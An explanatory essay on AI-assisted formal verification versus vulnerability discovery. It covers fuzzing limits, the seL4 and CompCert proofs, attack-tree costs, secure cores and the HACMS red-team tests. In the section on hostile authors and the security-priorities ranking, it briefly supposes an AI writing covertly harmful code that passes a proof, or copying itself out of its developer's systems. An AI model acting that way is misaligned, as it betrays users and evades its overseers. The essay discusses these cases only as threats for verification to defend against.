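# Can AI-Driven Software Verification Outpace AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovery?

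## What is the difference between finding a bug and proving there is none?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do, on every input the proof covers. Vulnerability discovery means searching a program for flaws an attacker could use. Until recently both jobs needed scarce specialists, and verification took so many of their hours that it was done only for a few small, critical programs. AI has reduced the specialist time both jobs need. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how a found bug differs from a finished proof.

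A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owners did not intend. NIST's *vulnerability* entry, in the US standards institute's glossary, lists more than a dozen definitions, and several include weaknesses that someone might trigger by accident. So a flaw counts even if nobody has attacked it yet. An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to cause harm, and building one can take far more work than finding the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. NIST's *patch management* (2016) entry describes patches as often the only fully effective remedy, but a patch only protects machines on which it has been installed.

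### A message that does not fit

Most of the ideas fit into one small routine, written here in the C language, which copies a message into a buffer (a stretch of memory of fixed size):

```
void store(const char *msg, size_t n) {
    char buf[20];
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = msg[i];
}
```

The buffer has 20 places, numbered 0 to 19. The variable `n` is the length of the message, and the loop copies one character at a time. A ten-character message fits, but with a 24-character message the loop writes the last four characters into the memory just past the buffer, which is called a buffer overflow. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has nearly the same example, in which a user types a 24-character surname into a 20-character array.

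The result depends on what the neighbouring memory held. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016), a paper about a C compiler, gives a one-line example of the error. The stray write can land in unused padding and do no harm. It can also overwrite the address at which the program was due to continue, so that the program continues from a place its programmer never chose. MITRE lists crashes and the execution of unauthorised code among the usual consequences. The harmless case is a problem for testers because a test can overflow the buffer and still appear to pass.

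A memory-safe program never reads or writes memory it should not. C leaves this to the programmer. Languages such as Java, Go and Rust normally check the position before each write and stop the program if the position is out of range. This still takes a server down but doesn't give an attacker control of it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends such languages, and its *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls them the most comprehensive mitigation for memory-safety flaws. They don't protect existing C code unless somebody rewrites it in one of them.

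### One bad input, or every input

Consider two claims about the routine. One is that some message makes it write outside its buffer. The other is that no message does. If Bad(x) means "message x causes an overflow", the claims are

∃x Bad(x)  and  ∀x ¬Bad(x).

The two claims are negations of each other, so exactly one is true, but they need different evidence. A single 24-character message that triggers the bug proves the existence claim, and anyone can confirm it by running the program. No number of harmless messages is enough to prove the universal claim. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point about testing in 1972. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for functions with a small finite set of inputs, because a tester can try them all.

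Real programs rarely have so few possible inputs. Fuzzing tests a program with many automatically generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail, and Google runs a free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service processed 10 trillion test inputs a day. An input of n bytes can take 256ⁿ values. At the 2017 rate, trying every eight-byte input would take about 5,000 years, and a 24-byte message has around 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible values.

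Fuzzers get round this by tracking which parts of the code each input reaches and building new inputs from the ones that reached new code. This works very well for finding bugs. By May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* had helped to identify and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to its project page. A fuzzer would find the bug in the copy routine above in under a minute, because any message longer than 20 characters triggers it.

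*STADS (2018)* uses statistics from ecology to estimate how much one can conclude when a fuzzer finds nothing. Ecologists use the species they have caught to estimate how many they have yet to see. The same statistics give the probability that the next test input will reveal a new kind of program behaviour. In one campaign, that probability had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. On this view, testing can show the absence of bugs with a calculable likelihood, though not with certainty.

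*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems (2023)* is more pessimistic about a related method, which ecologists use to estimate a fish population by catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times. It can be unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the formula needs two independent catches, which program outputs don't provide. So after 300 hours of fuzzing without a finding, it is unclear what to believe about the flaws that remain. Using either estimate for security also has a simpler problem, because the STADS probability describes inputs drawn the way the fuzzer draws them, and an attacker can choose inputs differently.

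Software can be fuzzed for years and still contain many vulnerabilities. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, which opens media files on many Linux desktops. It had been fuzzed continuously for seven years when a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. The project had only two active fuzz targets, which are small test programs that each feed generated inputs to one entry point of a library. Together they reached about 19% of the code, so the fuzzing gave no evidence about whether the rest had bugs.

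A fuzzer can also reach the flawed code and still miss the bug. In another of GitHub's examples, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times and missed a division by zero that occurs when one field equals 4,312. Some flaws need inputs that fuzzers never try. One in the library libxml2 appears only with an input larger than 2 gigabytes, while a popular fuzzer caps its inputs at about 1 megabyte.

### Proving the copy safe

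Before anyone can prove the universal claim, someone has to write it down exactly. This statement of what a program must or must not do is called a specification, and a proof shows that the program meets it. The specification for the copy routine can be short: for every message and every length `n`, whenever the routine writes to place `i` of the buffer, 0 ≤ i < 20.

The next step is to turn the specification into proof obligations, which are statements that must hold at particular points in the code. Only one line writes to the buffer. Since `i` starts at 0 and only increases, the lower bound holds, and it remains to show that i < 20 whenever execution reaches that line. The loop body runs only while i < n, so the proof must derive i < 20 from i < n for every possible n. This is impossible because n = 24 and i = 20 satisfy i < n but not i < 20, and that counterexample exposes the bug.

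Now add a length check before the loop:

```
    if (n > 20) return;
```

Because of the length check, n ≤ 20 in any execution that reaches the loop. Inside the loop, i < n, so i < 20, as the proof requires. This argument does not depend on the message's contents, and it covers every length at once.

Suppose the programmer had typed 21 in the check by mistake. The routine still accepts a ten-character message and rejects a 24-character one, so two sensible tests pass. Only a message of exactly 21 characters overflows the buffer, by one byte. In the proof, the check now gives n ≤ 21 and therefore i ≤ 20, but the obligation requires i ≤ 19. A decent fuzzer would probably catch this bug too, but the person writing the proof can't miss it. The same would be true of the division by zero at 4,312.

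The routine also reads from `msg`, and the reads are safe only if the message contains `n` characters. The proof can assume this as a precondition, but then we must prove it for every piece of code that calls the routine. Larger proofs consist mostly of checking that such assumptions hold. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that around 80% of the properties they proved concerned invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must keep true.

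Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can settle every statement of this kind, so a person or a machine has to search for each proof. Checking a finished proof is much easier. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean each have one at their core. The checker's result doesn't depend on who found the proof or how many attempts failed first.

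### What a proof takes for granted

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. The specification above has a hole, because a routine that throws away every message satisfies it. Leroy makes the same observation in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* about compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. A compiler that always stops with an error message never produces wrong code, so it satisfies the correctness theorem but is useless.

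The trusted base is everything a proof assumes to be correct: the specification, the model of the machine, the proof checker, and the hardware. For seL4 in 2009, it included the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code, and the processor. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say they proved that the kernel has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to get it right, and that the proof rules out whole classes of error. For example, if the stated assumptions hold, no program running on the kernel can subvert it with a buffer overflow.

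The trusted base can also shrink. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof from the C code to the binary that the processor runs, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Of the things that users of his own verified compiler must still trust, Leroy worries least about the proof checker. He considers the most delicate to be the assumption that the formal definition of C matches the language programmers actually use.

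*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* groups verification with fuzzing as a useful tool that gives little or no empirical evidence about undiscovered vulnerabilities. That seems right for flaws outside the specification or in the trusted base, but it is misleading for flaws the specification covers, because the proof rules those out.

### What proofs cost before AI

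The seL4 team took 2.2 person-years to write the kernel, including a prototype in another language, and about 20 to prove it correct. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the proof has about 200,000 lines. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, instead counts about 25 person-years for everything from design to proof, with 7,500 of the 8,700 lines verified.

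About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that another project could reuse, and Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel of the same kind to take only 6. Changes still took a lot of work to re-verify. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but needed about a person-year of re-verification, because it broke invariants throughout the kernel.

In return, verification uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered before verification began in earnest. Many of the defects were simple typing errors, some of which could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

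The other standard example is CompCert, Leroy's verified C compiler. In 2009 the proof development had 42,000 lines and had taken about 3 person-years. By the time of the 2016 paper, the compiler had grown, and the figures were 100,000 lines and 6 person-years.

Both programs are small, and it's unclear how the effort of verification grows with size. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues from limited data, mostly on seL4, that effort rises with the square of the amount of code. If so, a program of 100,000 lines would have needed about 2,000 person-years. The Linux kernel, at 40 million lines, would need 128 million person-years, even starting from the more optimistic estimate of 8 for a kernel like seL4. That last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it scales up one project by a factor of 4,000 and assumes that Linux would be verified as a single unit,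 which no sensible team would do. Still, such rapid growth in effort would help explain why verification was limited to kernels, compilers and cryptography while other developers tested and patched their software.

AI has reduced the effort needed to write proofs as well as to find bugs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs (2026)* reports that an AI agent took about 96 hours to produce a 7,800-line compiler proof, while a comparable proof written by hand had taken several months.

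### What "outpace" could mean

There are three ways in which verification could outpace vulnerability discovery, or fall behind it, and they needn't agree.

Price per result compares the cost of one more working exploit with that of one more verified component, but these results aren't equivalent. An exploit works against one program until the program's owners patch it, while a proof about a copy routine rules out every overflow in that routine. A proof could therefore cost much more than an exploit and still be better value.

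Rate of improvement is how quickly the effort each job takes falls, or how quickly the largest feasible job grows. Verification could improve faster than vulnerability discovery for years and still be behind, because it started very far back, at half a person-day per line.

The third measure is the share of exposed software that its owners have closed to attack by patching, verifying or replacing it. This is the measure that matters to the people who use the software, and it can stay flat while the other two rise quickly. For example, researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic, but *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that it saw limited adoption and that the unverified OpenSSL remained more popular.

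## Why would finished proofs favour defenders?

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender who relies on patching has to find them all and can't tell when the job is done. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* gives the example of Firefox. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in one month with the help of Claude Mythos and other AI models, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and it still doesn't know how many are left. Galois' answer is a proof, which it calls "the last patch you need", but it develops formal-verification tools and so has an interest in that answer.

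If Galois is right, finished proofs make software defence-dominant, which means that added effort on both sides helps the defender more than the attacker. The full argument goes like this:

1. An attack on a program's code has to make the program violate some security property.
2. If a proof checker has accepted a proof of that property, no input can violate it.
3. An attacker with more intelligence or computing power therefore gains nothing against that property.
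4. Checking a proof is cheap, and anyone can repeat the check.
5. So the defender can finish, while the attacker has to keep searching.

If the trusted base is sound, it follows logically that a proved property has no violations for attackers to find, however long they search. The argument also depends on empirical questions, such as whether attackers need to violate the proved properties, whether the trusted base contains a flaw, and whether users are running the version of the program that was proved.

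### What extra effort buys an attacker

Suppose a random input triggers a flaw with probability q. The chance that at least one of k independent inputs triggers it is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If q is one in 100 million, an attacker who tries 100 million inputs has a 63% chance of success, and one who tries a billion is almost certain to succeed. A cleverer attacker picks more promising inputs, which raises q. So with enough effort, an attacker will eventually find any flaw.

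A proof makes q exactly zero, so the formula gives zero for every k. Choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help an attacker either, because no bad input exists.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue the converse in *Provably safe systems* (2023), that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very likely find and exploit the vulnerabilities. This is a bit too strong, since code can be free of flaws without anyone having proved it. But without a proof, its owner can't know that, and has to keep looking for flaws for as long as attackers do.

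Cryptography is a partial exception. A proof that an encryption protocol keeps messages secret usually shows that anyone who could break that secrecy could also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard. A sufficiently clever attacker might solve it, and the proof would then no longer guarantee secrecy. A proof that an encryption library's code never writes outside its buffers doesn't depend on such a problem, so it can hold against every attacker.

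### Chlipala's shortcut

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, argues in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* that a specification doesn't have to list every kind of attack. Such a list would be long, since user input alone can overflow a buffer, run as a database command or run as a script in somebody's browser. It would also become outdated as attackers invent new techniques after the software has shipped.

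His argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a system has been proved to meet a specification that allows some behaviours and forbids others, and that at least one forbidden behaviour could be written as a program. If an attacker could inject code of their choice into the running system, they could inject that program and make the system violate its specification. This contradicts the proof, so there can't be a way to inject such code.

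Let B be the set of behaviours the program can produce across all inputs, and let S be the set of behaviours the specification allows. The proof establishes that B ⊆ S. Code injection would put every programmable behaviour into B, including some behaviour BAD that is not in S, so the proof rules out code injection.

A proof can rule out arbitrary code execution even if the specification is very weak. Chlipala imagines an internet service that adds positive numbers. A full specification would give the correct sum for every request, but a weaker one could require only that the service output positive numbers. An attacker who could run arbitrary code on the service could make it return zero, which a proof of the weaker specification shows cannot happen.

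The same reasoning covers some failures that don't involve injected code. In another of his examples, an online-shopping agent has a bug that makes it keep repeating the last order. The bug violates a strict rule such as "only place orders the user has approved". It also violates a loose one such as "never exceed the card's spending limit", because a proof has to cover the case where the repeated order was enormous.

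The shortcut rules out only an attacker with complete freedom. A weak specification such as "outputs are positive" gives no protection against a flaw that only lets someone change the answer from 5 to 7, because both answers are positive. Chlipala also concedes that people sometimes overlook a whole category of requirements, such as that a program's response time must not leak secrets.

### When the author is the attacker

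Chlipala writes about outsiders who try to take over a program. Others apply the idea to programs whose author might be hostile, a case that matters more now that AI systems write so much code.

A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on whether the program or the proof came from a careful engineer, a criminal or an AI system that nobody understands. *Provably safe systems* therefore describes proofs as valid whether or not the AI that produced them is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers intended. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses "vericoding" for the resulting division of labour, in which a person writes the specification, an AI writes both the code and the proof, and the person needs only a small checker. In *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a Cambridge lecture, Khachaturov (2026) similarly argues that if we can't trust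 the author's reasoning, we should build systems that reject invalid reasoning automatically.

Code review doesn't have this property, because it depends on the reviewer. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues point out in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that AI agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots, so one agent reviewing another's work gives weaker assurance than one person reviewing another's. They list formal verification among the more independent safeguards.

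However, Chlipala's shortcut doesn't work against hostile authors. An outsider who injects code gains the power to do anything, and almost any specification forbids something. A hostile author can write in only the one harmful behaviour they want, provided the specification allows it. For example, the message-copying routine's specification covers only writes to the buffer, so a hostile author could add a line that also sends each message to a stranger, and the proof would still go through.

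So the author's identity is irrelevant only for the properties that somebody proved. It matters as much as before for everything else, and somebody the users trust has to write the specification, or at least read it.

The human work of checking a finished proof is now mainly reading its specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Google DeepMind's proof about the Signal messaging app, AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. Lean's proof checker verifies the 6.5 million lines, so a sceptic has to read only the 26,000. That is tedious but feasible, and about 250 times less than reading everything.

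### Where the argument depends on facts

It is an empirical question whether the proved properties are the ones attackers need to violate. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* describes a proof as closing the gap between the specification and the code. Attackers can still use the gap between the specification and the world, or a side channel (an unintended source of information, such as timing or power use). According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the Signal proof left out side channels, group chats, the phone apps and key generation. An attacker can therefore still try to get someone's messages through the phone app, even if the proof is correct.

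Logic doesn't guarantee a sound trusted base either. For example, *who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean. The proofs covered compressing and decompressing data, but the fuzzing found two flaws elsewhere. One was in the code that reads the headers of archive files, which had no proofs. That code took a size from the file and requested that much memory without checking the number. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a Lean program needs to run. Every proof about a running Lean program depends on the runtime being correct, so this flaw matters well beyond lean-zip.

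I read this as mostly supporting the logic, while showing why "verified" shouldn't be taken to describe a whole program. The same post describes a similar result from 2011, when researchers tested the verified C compiler CompCert and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. A shared trusted base concentrates risk because one flaw can undermine many proofs at once, but repairing that flaw restores them all.

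Hardware is the lowest layer of the trusted base, and the assumptions there are about physics. In a Rowhammer attack, rapid repeated access to one part of a memory chip flips bits in a neighbouring part. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't rule out this attack. Omohundro says physical models are supported by a combination of inference from fundamental physics and experimental tests. This is a sensible basis for engineering, but it is a different kind of evidence from a proof.

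Finally, the proved version has to be the one that runs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that the multi-core version of the seL4 microkernel, for processors that do several things at once, remains unverified. Somebody who chose seL4 for its proof and then switched to that version would lose the guarantee. Even a proof about machine code can cover less than what people run. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the Signal proof covered a small test program built around the library's one-to-one messaging code rather than the whole library.

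### Does the defender really get to finish?

If a program never changes, finished proofs favour defenders because a verification project has a definite list of proof obligations, and the work ends when all of them are proved. Bug hunting has no such list, so an attacker who has found nothing after a year can't conclude that there is nothing to find. Even a working exploit lasts only until the bug is patched.

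The defenders' advantage is limited because an attacker may need to succeed only once, and a later patch can't undo a data theft. Defenders benefit from finishing a proof only if they finish before the theft.

Most programs also keep changing, and a proof covers only one version. Every new feature needs its own proof and may break old ones. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* adds that many changes to ordinary software, perhaps most, also alter the specification, for example by changing the form of an output. It also warns that trouble with a proof can mean that the theorem is false and can't be proved. It is still useful for the defender to learn that the program lacks the property, but the defender's work isn't finished.

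Whether the end state survives change therefore depends on how much effort re-proving takes. If it took as much as the seL4 team needed, only software that rarely changed could stay verified. Chlipala expects that effort to fall sharply. He thinks organisations should stop treating finished code as scarce, and that within some years they will regenerate all of it from formal specifications whenever a new security concern comes up, for about the price of a software subscription. If he's right, finishing the proofs would become a routine part of every release, and defenders would still get most of the advantage expected from finished proofs.

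A finished proof of one program does not cover everything an attacker can reach. One response is Vitalik Buterin's idea of a secure core, a small proved part that protects the rest of the system.

### Secure against what?

A proof makes a program secure against a class of attack, namely every attack that would violate the proved property, assuming the trusted base is sound. "Secure" without qualification would mean that attackers can't achieve their aims by any route, and some routes don't involve a software flaw at all:

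- A thief logs in with a stolen password. The login program is supposed to admit whoever presents the right password, and it does.
- An employee believes a forged request and approves a payment they have the authority to approve.
- A dishonest insider copies files that their job allows them to read.
- An administrator makes a private folder public by mistake, and the server follows its settings.
- An intruder gets into the building and removes a disk or tampers with the machine.

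Well-resourced attackers use such methods. Gekker and colleagues recommend that testers hired by AI companies to simulate attacks by the most capable states should have insider credentials, physical access to the site and permission to deceive staff.

Proofs can still limit the damage. One project in the same agenda is a verified network, guaranteed to stop any machine, process or AI agent from uploading more than a set amount of data to the outside. The limit would apply no matter who had logged in or how they got the password. It would reduce how much data a thief could steal through the network, but it would not help with the missing disk.

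### How security researchers rank it

*AI Security Priorities* is also the best available evidence of how much specialists want this work done. It comes mainly from the research organisation RAND and the security company Irregular. They asked 14 people from industry, government and civil society to rate the importance of possible projects for securing AI. Formal verification came ninth, with a score of 35.20, while a national strategy to deter attacks on AI assets came first with 46.89.

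The project that people rated was research into provable ways of stopping an unaligned AI from taking specific actions, such as copying itself out of its developer's computers. That is narrower than "formal verification" suggests, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about the value of proving ordinary software correct. According to the accompanying chapter, which is closer to the general argument, proofs eliminate whole classes of vulnerabilities but can't eliminate every risk.

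The ranking is also fragile. Participants gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so the number of 5s largely decides the result. Ten raters would produce a score of 35.20 if three gave a 5, five gave a 4 and two gave a 3. Changing one 4 to a 5 would raise the score to 44.2 and put verification fourth, while changing one 5 to a 4 would lower it to 26.2 and drop verification out of the top ten.

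Verification did much worse on cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated by dividing importance by effort, then by one plus the number of existing projects on the topic. Verification scored 0.03, while the top scorer, an online hub for security guidance, got 2.29 even though its importance was only 8.75. If both sets of numbers are right, the combined divisor for effort and existing work must have been roughly 300 times larger for verification than for the hub.

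Some authors disclose a commercial stake in the recommendations. One co-founded a company whose products fit the chapter on verification. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. A bigger reason to treat the low score with caution is that the agenda describes the field as of early 2026, and effort estimates for this kind of work go out of date quickly. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

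## What if only part of the software is verified?

Nearly all software in use is still unverified, even after Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries. Attackers can choose their targets, and the weakest-link objection is that they will choose whatever nobody has verified. If several programs give access to the same data, a defender could prove most of them correct without making the attacker's job any harder. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker has to break one part of the system or every part.

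### The cheapest way in

Suppose a company keeps its customer records on a network with three programs facing the internet. It would cost an attacker $2,000 to break into the file server, $20,000 to break into the mail server and $50,000 to break into the login gateway. Any one of them leads to the records. The cheapest part to break is the weakest link, and it sets the attacker's price P:

P = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) = min($2,000, $20,000, $50,000) = $2,000

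A proof that rules out every useful attack on a program makes the cost of attacking that program infinite. If the company verifies the mail server and the gateway, the cheapest attack still costs min($2,000, ∞, ∞) = $2,000, so the company gains nothing from verifying two of its three programs. Verifying only the file server would have raised the cost to $20,000.

The value of a proof depends on what else the company has proved. Verifying the mail server is worth nothing by itself, but it adds $30,000 to the price once the company has verified the file server.

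Large organisations run far more than three programs, which makes the problem worse. Suppose an organisation runs 999, with attack costs spread evenly at random between zero and $100,000. On average, the cheapest program to attack costs about $100. If the organisation verifies 900 programs chosen at random, the cheapest of the remaining 99 costs about $1,000. Verifying 90% of the programs therefore makes the cheapest attack ten times more expensive, but $1,000 is still very little for an attack on the network.

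Verifying the 900 programs that are cheapest to break would instead raise the cost of an attack to about $90,000. But the organisation would have to know which programs those are, and AI can change the ranking. If a new model cuts the cost of breaking the login gateway from $50,000 to $500, an attacker can get in for $500, however expensive the other programs are to break.

### When an attacker has to break every layer

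Web browsers put barriers one behind another. A malicious page has to take over the part of the browser that displays pages, then escape from the sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what the code inside it can reach), then break into the operating system's kernel. If these steps cost $2,000, $20,000 and $50,000, the attacker pays for all of them:

P = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = $2,000 + $20,000 + $50,000 = $72,000

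Now any one fully verified layer makes the sum infinite and blocks the route. The sum is also less sensitive to sudden progress in AI. If the cost of breaking the kernel fell to $500, the attacker would still have to pay $22,500.

| What the defender has verified | Price if any one part gives access | Price if the attacker must break all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 | $72,000 |
| The two dearest parts | $2,000 | Route blocked |
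| The cheapest part | $20,000 | Route blocked |
| The two cheapest parts | $50,000 | Route blocked |
| All three | Route blocked | Route blocked |

Both rules come from attack trees, which diagram the ways an attacker can reach a goal. Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* gives a goal the cost of its cheapest step when any one step is enough, and the total cost of all its steps when the attacker needs every one. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) treats goals whose steps must happen in a fixed order as a separate case. The order doesn't change the total cost, but the attack may take longer because the steps can't run in parallel.

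Adding up the prices of separate barriers overstates the price of an attack when one step opens two of them. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) gives the example of an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then an office door. Distracting a guard costs $30 and sneaking in costs $80, so pricing the barriers separately gives $110, but a forged badge that opens both costs $100.

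A safer method is to list every complete route, add up the cost of the steps on each, counting a shared step once, and take the cheapest route. Counting shared steps once matters for software because layers often share code. If all three browser layers used the same library, and a single $6,000 flaw in it worked against each layer, the attack would cost $6,000 instead of $72,000.

Even the full $72,000 may not deter attackers, because they can reuse the same exploits on every machine that runs the same software. Across a million machines, $72,000 comes to about 7 cents each. Adding unverified layers makes it uneconomic to attack a single modest target but does much less against mass attacks, whereas a verified layer can stop both.

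### Buterin's secure core

Vitalik Buterin's essay of 18 May 2026, *A shallow dive into formal verification*, gives the main reply to the weakest-link objection. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain on which programs hold money. A thief who finds a flaw in such a program can empty it, and the owners may be unable to recover the money.

He doesn't expect anyone to verify everything. He thinks AI will by default produce a lot of careless code and more bugs. He also thinks people should sometimes accept this, since a program with minor bugs can be better than no program. He expects software to split into a secure core and an insecure edge. Programs at the edge run in sandboxes, with only the permissions they need. The core manages everything else. It can still protect people if an edge program fails, but if the core fails, they lose their data and money.

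His candidates for cores are the operating system's kernel (or part of it), Ethereum, the systems that run connected devices, and eventually hardware, at least for computation that doesn't have to be fast. He wants developers to keep these cores small, or even shrink them, and to use what they gain from AI to improve security. If verification effort grows with the square of the amount of code, a core one-tenth the size would need one-hundredth of the effort.

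A verified core can be useful even if it is very small. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, list RockSalt, a verified checker for a browser sandbox, at about 100 lines of code and 10,000 lines of proof. The work took less than two person-years and was done before AI could help.

Buterin also points out that verification works best when the goal is much simpler than the code. One of his examples is a STARK, a kind of cryptographic proof that a program P, given input x, produced output y. The software is very complicated, but its main security property fits in a sentence: if the software accepts the proof, then either P(x) = y or somebody has broken the underlying cryptography.

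Buterin has an obvious stake in Ethereum becoming one of the cores, and his essay is a forecast. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) also expects developers to build systems around verifiable components, although he doesn't gain much confidence in a system from hearing that somebody has verified it.

Blockchains also provide some evidence for the objection. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* attributes around 80% of one year's losses to attacks on components outside the blockchain, such as key theft and social engineering (deceiving people into helping). No proof about code would have prevented these losses. Nethermind sells verification, so reporting this goes against its commercial interest.

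### What the boundary has to guarantee

Let e be the cost of breaking into an edge program, b the cost of getting from there into the core, and d the cost of attacking the core directly. The price of anything the core protects is then

P = min(d, e + b)

The proofs are meant to make both d and b infinite. Without a boundary, b is zero, and the attacker pays only e. Putting a program in something called a sandbox isn't enough to make the sum apply. Several conditions have to hold:

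- Every route from the edge to the core's secrets crosses the boundary. A camera that can write directly into the core's memory would be a way round it.
- The edge program doesn't already hold what the attacker wants. A mail program in a perfect sandbox still has the mail, so the mail costs only e to steal.
- The core treats requests from the edge as possibly hostile. If the core pays any invoice that the mail program forwards, an attacker can take the money without crossing the boundary.
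- No single flaw opens both the edge program and the core, as the forged badge did.

Permissions are probably the hardest of these to get right on a personal computer. Much of what people want to protect, such as messages, documents and photographs, is in the large and constantly changing programs that Buterin would leave at the edge. A secure core can stop a flaw in the photo viewer from exposing somebody's bank account, but it can't protect the photographs themselves, because the viewer needs to open them.

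### An attacker on board

The best evidence that confinement can work comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme launched in 2012 by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its researchers used formal methods to rebuild the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots.

A red team of professional testers tried to break into each vehicle. They had the source code and design documents but were not allowed physical access, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. Fisher and colleagues explain that the programme focused on remote attacks because an attacker can use them against many vehicles at once.

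Before the rebuild, the red team had six weeks with the vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team could take control of the quadcopter mid-flight and shut out the legitimate operator.

The quadcopter's original software was a single block with no security. Researchers split it up and replaced much of it, partly using a new language that generates memory-safe C code. The result had about 80,000 lines of what they call high-assurance code. They proved that the system was memory-safe and discarded every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that any valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually take effect. An attacker could still jam the radio. The new version had most of the old functions, including about 80% of the GPS navigation. The red team spent another six weeks on it and couldn't break in.

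The next phase tested partial verification directly. Designers can rarely replace all the software on a vehicle, so the researchers added an unverified Linux system that ran a vision application and had access to the camera and Wi-Fi hardware. The seL4 microkernel kept Linux in one partition of the mission computer and the verified security-critical code in another.

This time the red team started with administrator access to the Linux partition and could run any code there. The researchers had effectively set e to zero in the formula, so the test measured only b. After six weeks the red team had neither escaped from the partition nor disrupted the vehicles' operation. In one test it attacked from inside Linux while the quadcopter was flying. The attack destroyed the vision application, but every function needed for flight kept working.

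Without such a boundary, an attacker who exploits a flaw in a camera can take control of the whole aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a demonstration in which a red team broke into a quadcopter through an unpatched flaw in its video camera, took over its communications and flew it back to the team's base.

The helicopter was tested in a similar way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes a flight in which rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the mission computer. Some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter kept operating safely. In the programme's last phase, it also had a verified geofence, which overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The geofence limits the damage even when a harmful command comes from a component that the rest of the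 system trusts.

*The HACMS program* has three authors, two of whom worked at DARPA, so it is largely the programme's own account of its success. The red team's failure over six weeks is also only a test result, and it predates AI attackers. The seL4 proof is stronger evidence that the partition holds, while the red team's work mainly helps check that the researchers had configured and connected everything as the proof assumed.

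An aircraft is also a favourable case. The most important thing to protect is flight control, which a vision application doesn't need to do its job. The researchers could redesign the software to keep the two separate, which is harder on an office network with decades of old programs.

Adoption has been slow even in the armed forces. DARPA reports that the tools have reached parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries. But the Air Force was still preparing to test formal-methods software on its Reaper drones 13 years after HACMS began, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*.

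### A flaw beneath the proofs

In HACMS, the unverified code ran beside the verified code. Unverified code can also lie underneath, as in lean-zip, the compression program with proofs in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* details the April 2026 fuzzing experiment.

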